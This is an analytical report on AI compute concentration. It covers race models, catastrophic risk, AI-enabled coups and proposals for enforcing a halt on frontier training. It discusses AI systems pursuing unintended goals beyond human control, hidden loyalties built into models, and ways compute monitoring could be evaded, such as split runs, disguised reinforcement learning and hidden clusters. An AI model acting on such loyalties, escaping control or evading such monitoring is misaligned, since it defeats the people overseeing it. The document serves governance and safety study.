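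Electricity could become the tightest limit on a single site. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by 2030, more than any existing industrial site uses, and expect power to constrain growth before chips or money do. Berg and Ho are more optimistic about a government-backed project. They estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts at the end of 2027, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that American companies already planned to add that year. Their plan depends on the government using emergency powers to give the project priority, which a merged private company could not do.

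Chip production is harder to speed up. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a chipmaking machine, and the manufacturer then needs more time to install it and reach a good yield of working chips. A merger can pool chips already installed as soon as the contracts and networks allow, but it cannot quickly increase the supply of new ones, because the merged company would still be waiting for the same machines.

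## Do fewer compute-rich developers make a catastrophe more or less likely?

Fewer frontier developers would probably mean less racing and fewer chances for one reckless company to cause a disaster. But a small group could then seize power with AI more easily, and outsiders would find it harder to spot mistakes. Which effects matter more depends on the kind of catastrophe and on how far ahead the leading developer is.

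Catastrophic risk here means loss of control, mass-casualty misuse or a seizure of power. People lose control if an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Misuse means using AI to kill a very large number of people, for example by designing a pathogen. In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take over a country without the popular or armed support a takeover normally requires.

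### Why earlier arrival might be riskier

A merger of the five American developers might bring the models six to eleven months earlier. Earlier arrival would not in itself make them more dangerous, but the usual argument is that it leaves less time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race shortens this time and diverts resources from safety research. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

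The benefit of a pause depends on how much safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 75% as the upper end of a range. Each month of safety research in the model lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%. By Gan's formula, if safety research continued during a pause at the start of the period, a six-month pause would cut the risk to about 57% and an eleven-month pause to about 43%.

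Someone can accept that concentration speeds up AI and still deny that it raises the risk of catastrophe. They might expect a few more months of safety research to achieve little, and if it achieved nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems. Or they might expect a merged developer to do more safety research. Gan's model leaves out this second possibility, because safety knowledge in the model does not grow faster when a developer has more chips.

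### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by skimping on safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

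Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

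With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when there are two teams and 0.2 when there are five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With more teams, each one wins less often and so suffers from its own carelessness less often, but cutting corners improves its chances of winning by as much as before. The table gives the risk in other cases with µ = 1.

| Teams | *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | *e* = 1, capabilities public | *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *e* = 0.5, capabilities public |
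|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 96% |

The first few rivals account for most of the increase in risk. A lone team would take full precautions because it has nobody to beat. Going from five teams to one therefore removes all of the risk, much more than going from fifty to five. Lower enmity between teams also reduces risk most when there are few of them.

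When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and the risk of disaster is highest when the top two teams are close in capability. The winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1, a lead of 0.1 means a 90% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.9 means a 10% risk.

Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk of catastrophe. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. But this happens only when capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does.

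The model does not include compute, so a merger removes a competitor without making the merged team stronger. If pooled chips also widened the leader's lead, the risk would fall further. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that complete safety is possible, that the race has one winner, and that teams choose once, without responding to each other.

### What later models change

Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of competitors, from 53% when two laboratories race to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan calculates a 6% risk for several laboratories under a common rule, and a single laboratory would have the same incentives. Racing is riskier because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and each extra rival gives it more business to win by arriving early.

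These percentages depend heavily on the assumed 75% risk at full speed. If that risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the fast race it is meant to explain. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though the survey questions did not assume a race at full speed.

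In Gan's model, each new laboratory has its own chips, so adding laboratories also adds compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms. Splitting the pool among more firms still raises the risk, because they move resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster at arrival reverses once the number of firms passes a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect the result to leave them worse off. Mergers help in some of these cases but not all.

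*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared danger, however large, would not stop companies from racing. If a rival will launch anyway and a disaster would hit everyone, the disaster would harm a company equally whether it goes first or second, so the risk doesn't affect its decision.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different result because their two firms can pause, resume and respond to each other. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm moves further above it. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. A firm with a lead can stop and wait until safety research or its rival catches up. The two papers differ mainly on whether one company's pause makes the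 world safer, which it does if the company is well ahead but not if somebody else is about to take the same step.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot respond at all, so knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits real developers better, since they release models often and react to each other. Gan considers the extreme case, in which laboratories publish every finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of a common rule. In practice, publication would lag, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

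The incentive to race also depends on how much the loser keeps. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players for whom racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If they have even chances of winning, and winning is worth 1, losing safely 0.8 and catastrophe 0, then pausing together is worth 0.9 to each, while a player who races alone gets at most 0.85. If losing is worth nothing, racing alone is better than pausing together whenever it raises the player's chance of winning above 59%. Companies that can still sell a second-best model are closer to the first case than companies that expect one winner to take everything.

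Experiments give some evidence about which competitors take more risks. In the two-player game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half, but each unsafe move increases the chance of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind. Players in a game are a poor stand-in for companies with boards and safety teams, but the result suggests that a company close enough to catch the leader may be more dangerous than the leader.

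### The unilateralist's curse

Extra developers can add danger even without a race. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia. Many others could have done so and had not, but one person was enough, and rabbits became one of the country's most hated pests. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this kind of mistake is common. Suppose several well-meaning actors each estimate, with some random error, whether a step would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, the actor with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to take it, and that estimate tends to be further off in larger groups.

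If each developer independently has a 5% chance of taking a reckless step, such as releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, the chance that at least one takes it is 5% with one developer, 23% with five and 92% with fifty. For *N* developers who each have probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Frontier developers' errors are probably not independent, because the companies read the same research, hire from the same pool and use similar tests. If half of each developer's 5% chance of going ahead came from a mistake they would all make together, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 14% with five developers and 73% with fifty. If they shared every mistake, it would be 5% however many developers there were.

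The 5% chance per developer may also change with the number of developers. Companies that consider frontier AI too dangerous do not build it, so those that do tend to be less worried about the danger. If high costs leave only the five most determined developers, each may be more reckless than the average of fifty. If each has a 10% chance of taking the step, the chance that at least one of the five does is 41%, about the same as for ten developers at 5%.

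Actors who know about the curse can correct for it. In an example by Bostrom and colleagues where estimates are typically off by 1, the best rule is to act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse applies to agents of every kind. But a developer that knows the rule may not follow it under commercial pressure.

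*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. This is a good reason not to suppress unilateral action in general, but a weaker reason to accept more chances of a catastrophe, because one catastrophe could outweigh many successes. The curse also works in reverse, because if a useful step needs everyone's consent, each extra developer is another that might refuse.

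### A small group in control

Having fewer developers makes a seizure of power more likely. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do the work of those others would remove this check. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves rather than to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system before a government or army adopted it. A few people could also keep exclusive access to the strongest capabilities for planning, cyberattacks and weapons design.

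Concentration most directly affects who has exclusive access to advanced AI. If one developer is far ahead, its leaders could try to seize power using an internal model that nobody else can match. If five developers were at similar levels, the other four would have comparable AI with which to detect and resist the attempt. More developers mean more people in a position to try, but an attempt is much less likely to succeed against equally strong rivals. Forethought argued against a single Western project in a 2024 study, largely because of this risk.

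The risk also depends on who owns the chips. If a developer rents its compute, the owners could cut it off, so a plot to seize a country would have to include them or escape their notice. If a company designs its own chips, owns the data centres and trains the models, no outside owner could cut it off. Google is the clearest example among the five. Nobody has yet seized a country in this way, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement.

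### Theft, shared flaws and outside scrutiny

A few sites are easier to guard than many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint project by the United States and its allies, partly because it could train frontier models at heavily guarded facilities. At the time, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a policy research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a capable state would take stronger security.

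If each developer independently has a 10% chance of having its best model stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and over 99% with fifty. But if there were only one developer, every spy would target it, and pooled compute would make its model more dangerous if stolen. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

The number of developers affects the risk from hidden flaws differently from the risk from theft. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. With one developer, there is a 10% chance that a flaw reaches every user. With five independent developers, the chance that a flaw reaches at least some users rises to 41%, but the chance that flaws reach all of them falls to 0.001%. Fewer developers are safer if one uncontrolled system could cause a global catastrophe,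 but several are better if the world could recover with the help of systems that still worked.

Separate developers still share suppliers. Vipra and Myers West (2023) warned in *Computational Power and AI*, an AI Now Institute report, that concentrated compute creates single points of failure. A security hole in Nvidia's software could expose most developers at once, and a fault at a large cloud company could stop several of them. Splitting up the developers would not remove these weaknesses, because they come from concentration among the companies that make and own the chips.

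Outside scrutiny is also weaker if few organisations can afford to repeat an experiment. Vipra and Myers West reported that the largest academic model had used 1% as much compute as the largest industrial one. Rival developers can partly make up for this because they have the chips and skills to check each other's claims. They also offer jobs to employees who leave over safety concerns. A sole developer would have no rivals to do either. On the other hand, a regulator can watch one company or five much more closely than fifty.

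### Pressure to release early

Vipra and Myers West also claimed that concentrated compute pushes cloud companies to release AI products before they are ready. These companies have spent heavily on data centres and want to protect their position, so they have reason to release quickly and tie customers to their services. The claim is about who owns the chips, and the report argues for it but does not measure the effect.

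Later evidence also indicates that developers rush, but it suggests that close rivals are the cause. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and the company moved resources away from other planned products. The hurried release of GPT-5 fits this pattern. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

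A developer without close rivals would keep its prices and customers for longer, so it would lose less money from a week of safety testing. But compute is expensive, which keeps the number of developers small and also makes each week's delay more costly when rivals are close. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that premature release becomes more likely as companies' technologies grow more alike. Firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. Frontier developers train similar models on similar chips, so on this account they are more likely to release too early than too late.

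### One, five and fifty developers

The table compares the channels using the illustrative probabilities above. In each case, the total compute is the 6.13 million H100e that the five American frontier developers had at the end of 2025, either held by one developer or split equally among five or fifty.

| Channel | One developer | Five developers | Fifty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per developer | 6.13 million H100e | 1.23 million | 123,000 |
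| Disaster caused by racing (Armstrong and colleagues, *e* = 1, µ = 1, public capabilities) | 0% | 83% | 98% |
| At least one reckless step (5% each, independent) | 5% | 23% | 92% |
| At least one stolen model (10% each, independent) | 10% | 41% | Over 99% |
| Same flaw rate, all users affected (10% each, independent) | 10% | 0.001% | Almost 0% |
| Seizure of power | Most likely to succeed | Harder unless one pulls ahead | Least likely to succeed |
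| Outside scrutiny | No peers, but easy to watch | Some peers, and easy to watch | Many peers, but hard to watch |

Having fewer developers lowers the risks from racing, recklessness and theft, but raises those from concentrated power and shared flaws. The rows can't be added up into a total risk because the harms differ in size. For example, a model stolen from one of fifty small developers would be much weaker than one stolen from a large merged developer.

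The number of companies is also a poor measure of how close the race is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026 even as the number of actors grew. Its index converts unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal competitors. For the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, that number is 4.5, so they were fairly evenly matched. OpenAI's fleet was 10% larger than Google DeepMind's, a lead of less than four weeks at its usual rate of growth.

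A close race between a few developers may be worse than a race with a clear leader, because none of them can slow down without falling behind. A leader with six months to spare could use them for safety work, which by Gan's formula might lower the risk from 75% to 57%. OpenAI's lead of a few weeks would lower it very little.

A close race between a few developers may also be worse than a wide field, because each competitor has enough compute to reach dangerous capabilities soon. In a field of fifty, each developer would have 123,000 H100e, only slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Each would be nearly two years behind where OpenAI was at the end of 2025, or about one year behind with algorithmic progress included. That would allow more time for safety research, though any of the fifty could still make a reckless release. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that fragmentation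 increases total speed, which counts against the wide field. Their result would matter less if progress depends on the largest single fleet of chips rather than on all developers' combined effort.

So the effect of a merger depends on which companies merge. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind merged, they would have 2.8 times Anthropic's compute, a lead of about nine months if compute grows fourfold a year. If Anthropic and Meta merged instead, they would be about two months ahead of OpenAI, with DeepMind close behind. Either merger would leave four developers, but only the first would create a clear leader. Even then, the lead would reduce catastrophic risk only if the leader used it for safety work, and it would have little reason to do so if a Chinese developer were close behind.

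## How could concentrated compute be used to stop frontier training?

Governments or companies could stop a frontier training run by denying it chips, and concentration means fewer of them would have to take part. Some of the tools already exist, such as cutting off a cloud customer or switching off a data centre under inspection. But banning new chip deliveries would leave about 20 million H100 equivalents in place, and 1% of these could train a frontier model in under three months. A halt would therefore have to reach nearly every large cluster, including those outside the five hyperscalers. Inspectors would also have to tell banned training from permitted work on the same chips.

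### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

Frontier clusters have become easier to detect as they have grown. Sastry and colleagues' example of a large system had 20,000 H100s and drew more than 25 megawatts, while Colossus 1 has eleven times as many chips. But satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing, and most large data centres in 2024 held general-purpose hardware. Detection works well for frontier training sites but much less well for small clusters.

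Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can disconnect them from the network or the power supply. A published algorithm is harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, for example, and failed. The power to cut off chips belongs to their holder, so Microsoft can lock out a customer, but only Google or a state could stop Google from using its own chips.

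Compute is also still easy to quantify, although a rule has to specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is half as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit, so a cluster's capacity differs by a factor of two depending on which is counted. Compute measures the size of a training run rather than its danger, and size predicts danger less well as training methods improve.

Chip manufacturing remains about as concentrated as it was in 2024. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules, according to Belfield. Nvidia's share of chip design is below the 90% or more that Sastry and colleagues reported, partly because their figure covers only graphics processors and leaves out Google's custom chips.

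### The steps of a halt

A halt would involve six steps. The table gives the actors and the state of the tools for each one.

| Step | Who would act | Tools that exist | Tools at the prototype or proposal stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | States | Reporting and testing rules for large runs | A ban above a set size (proposed) |
| Find large clusters | States, using chip makers' sales records | Satellite images, permits, company documents | Chip registry and on-chip location checks (proposed) |
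| Identify customers | Compute providers | Billing and usage records | Checks on all large customers, domestic and foreign (proposed) |
| Stop or cap runs | Compute providers and chip makers | Cutting off access or power | Limits built into chips (prototypes and proposals) |
| Verify compliance | Inspectors from several states | Inspection of switched-off chips | Monitoring of working chips (prototypes) |
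| Respond to breaches | States | Sanctions and export bans | Penalties agreed in advance (proposed) |

Much of the work on these steps comes from people who want a halt, including staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory. Their descriptions of the tools are useful, but their judgement that a step is feasible deserves some caution.

### Setting the limit

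Only states could set a binding limit on the size of training runs. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the next administration revoked it. The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. These rules require information and tests, but nobody has yet banned runs above a given size.

The compute limits in proposed bans on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a limit. The strictest is a draft treaty by MIRI staff, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes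 a "Compute Pause Button" and sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban new models on that scale. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only methods from an approved list. Developers could also train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP.

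The draft treaty also bans clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is banned, but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where it requires approval. The rule would therefore make a banned run impractical on a single unmonitored cluster, but not a run that requires approval.

Any fixed limit would need revision as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than earlier models needed. They would not use test scores as the limit, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

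### Finding the clusters

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten take this figure from a single test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 10,000 H100e needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building, while the equipment at a site with 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

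Sales records and company documents can reveal chips that satellites miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15% of the chips because it looked for just the largest sites. Of the untraced chips, about 1.1 million had Chinese owners and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

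Chip makers could make future chips easier to find. Barnett (2026), who also helped write the MIRI treaty, proposes in *The Closing Window* that every new AI chip should carry a tamper-resistant location check and stop working unless the check confirms its location. The check would always have to be on, because an owner who could disable it could move the chip unnoticed. The requirement would apply to the next generation of chips, so it would not help to find those already sold.

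Barnett also wants governments to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead, which would deliberately concentrate ownership. The chips would stay in a few places that inspectors could watch, but the companies that owned those places would gain more power over everyone else's access to AI.

### Identifying customers and cutting them off

Frontier developers mostly rent their chips, so compute providers can see how much compute developers use and interrupt their work. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues compare providers with banks and airlines, which must already check identities, keep records and turn some customers away. Providers would have four similar duties: protecting models from theft, recording how much compute each customer uses, checking what large customers report, and cutting off those who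 break the rules.

Banks call the identity check "know your customer". Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for compute providers in 2023, and Sastry and colleagues cite it to argue that providers should report large users to regulators. The 2023 US executive order called for such checks, but only on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to American customers, which would have brought in OpenAI and Anthropic.

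Providers already have much of the information they would need. They record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, along with basic technical data, for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate the size of a job and to tell large-scale training from inference. These records would not show what data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To learn that, providers would need either access to the customer's code or new "confidential computing" services that let customers prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.

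Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer rents 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, the chips would reach the limit in 29 days. The provider could calculate this time from the rental contract alone, and ask the customer to show before it runs out that the chips are not all being used for one run.

A developer could try to stay below the limit by splitting a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a common format, so that someone can add up the figures. They would also apply the same duties to companies that use their own chips. Google, for example, would then be checking itself, so a regulator would need its own inspectors there.

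A cloud provider that finds a breach can slow the job, stop it or close the account. It could also demand proof of government approval before renting out a large cluster. Stopping a run through the provider needs less new technology than any other method. To stop OpenAI, a government would have to instruct Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and any other company that rents it chips.

### Limits built into chips

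Chip makers could also build limits into the hardware, which would still work if a provider refused to cooperate. Al Ramiah and colleagues collect several designs. A FLOP cap would limit how much computation the hardware can do. With offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, so a regulator could stop the chip by refusing to renew it. A "fixed set" design would limit which chips can connect to each other, so an owner could not join small clusters into a large one. "Model locking" would restrict which models a chip can run. Sastry and colleagues add multiparty control, in which a risky run could start only if several parties consented.

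The Compute Pause Button combines these designs with tracking through chip registries and customer checks, and with legal controls on exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare how it would work to a tax system, in which the law defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it in advance, and audits catch the rest and show where the law needs to change. Similarly, a state would set the limit, licences and customer checks would block most violations, and inspections would find the others.

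Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require changes to hardware. Other proposals rely more on people than on such mechanisms. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and two include limits on a chip's speed or precision. Built-in limits come only with new chips. Updates could add some functions to older chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could choose not to install them.

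### Verifying that everyone has stopped

A country that stopped training would want proof that its rivals had stopped too. The MIRI treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a joint council, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Neither country could change the rules without the other's consent.

Most designs combine several methods, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, whose methods, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors on and around the chips, satellites and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI list up to a hundred measures, including most of the same ones as well as monitoring electricity use and checking where AI researchers work.

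Inspectors can also check what chips have been doing. A developer could declare and keep records of the jobs it ran, and inspectors could repeat part of the work to see whether they get the same result. Belfield describes a quicker test in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the chip's work.

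Auditors can check a very large fleet by testing a small random sample of its chips. If 1% of a registered fleet were secretly training a model, and every chip in the secret run failed the test, an auditor who tested 300 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But this works only for registered chips, so verification also depends on how well states have searched for unregistered ones.

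Barnett reports that methods for monitoring chips in use are still prototypes and would need to withstand attacks by states. Until those methods are ready, countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even if every other method fails. It also gives up the most, because nobody could use AI models on those chips.

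The best precedent is nuclear arms control. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other to inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the technology could work. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Responding to a breach

A provider can cut off a company's compute, but if a state breaches an agreement, other states have to respond. Under the MIRI treaty, members start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and may disrupt a project if these fail. Barnett thinks extreme cases might require military force.

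Access to chips could be used to reward or penalise countries. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI rules. He would build up to it in stages, starting with a chip registry and random audits. The agreement relies on the concentration of chip makers, and the threat of losing access is strongest against countries that still need to import chips.

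A response also has to come before the secret project catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between a leading country and a follower. Cooperation can continue as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As compute grows during the pause, a secret project would reach the leader's frozen level sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond.

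In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Matching safety research in both countries, with verification, extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These durations depend on the values chosen for the example, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring could make a pause last longer.

### Twenty million chips already installed

Control over ASML, TSMC or Nvidia can stop the flow of new chips but does not affect the stock. Suppose an agreement had stopped all deliveries at the end of 2025, when companies had sold about 20 million H100e. One per cent of that stock is 200,000 chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so at 40% utilisation they would provide

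200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the reporting level in the 2023 executive order, would then take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

With 8-bit arithmetic it could take half as long.

A halt by the five largest owners would not be enough either. They held 71% of the stock, which left everyone else with 5.8 million H100e, 29 times as many as this run needs. Most of the other owners probably don't have 200,000 chips in one place. But SpaceX had about seven times that number at two sites by mid-2026, and Chinese companies together held enough for about five such runs. A halt would have to include SpaceX and the Chinese companies too.

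Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. If the stock triples each year, the original 20 million unmonitored chips would be a third of it after one year and a ninth after two, but they could still do the same training runs.

The number of owners a halt must cover depends on the limit. The table shows how many H100s are needed to complete a run of each size in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The costs are based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, and exclude buildings and power.

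| Largest permitted run | Proposed in | H100s needed | Share of 20 million | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.0014% | $9 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 0.014% | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None of the four | 29,000 | 0.14% | $900 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 290,000 | 1.4% | $9 billion |

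Concentrated ownership therefore helps most when the limit is high. Very few companies could buy a $9 billion cluster of 290,000 chips, and it would be hard to hide, whereas many could afford a $9 million cluster of 290 chips, which satellites would not find. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could do a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. To enforce a limit below that level, states would have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections. A higher limit is easier to enforce but gives less protection, because it allows larger and possibly more dangerous models.

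### Training, research and inference on the same chips

A ban on large training runs would leave most of a developer's chips free for other work. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. A developer could use the free chips to look for better training methods through experiments that each stay below the limit. Those methods would make models from permitted runs more capable, and the developer could apply them to larger runs as soon as the ban ended.

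The MIRI treaty therefore restricts some research as well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a limit on compute effective. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Concentrated compute helps little here, because the research a ban would target can be done without a chip factory or a large data centre.

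The treaty permits inference on existing models, which would let people keep using AI and make a halt less disruptive. But the same chips could quickly return to training, and a cluster of 200,000 H100s would then pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours. Monthly inspections would be far too slow, so someone would have to monitor the chips continuously.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter alternative, decommissioning the chips and their supply chain. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They instead proposed keeping the chips running because they thought governments would be more likely to accept it.

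Newer training methods also make it harder to tell training from inference. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts is inference, and the chips that do it don't have to be synchronised with the others. A monitor that looked for thousands of synchronised chips could therefore mistake much of a reinforcement learning run for ordinary use of a model by customers. The MIRI treaty counts all reinforcement learning as training, but inspectors would still have to recognise it.

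Stopping inference becomes essential once a dangerous model exists. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. The largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte, and no known method can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If the model could do AI research, it could help find better methods without any large training run. States would then have to monitor clusters of a few chips, where concentrated ownership gives them hardly any advantage. Barnett concludes that a halt should begin before anyone trains such a model, but also says that nobody can know before training a model what it will be able to do.

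## What have chip export controls done to China's frontier AI?

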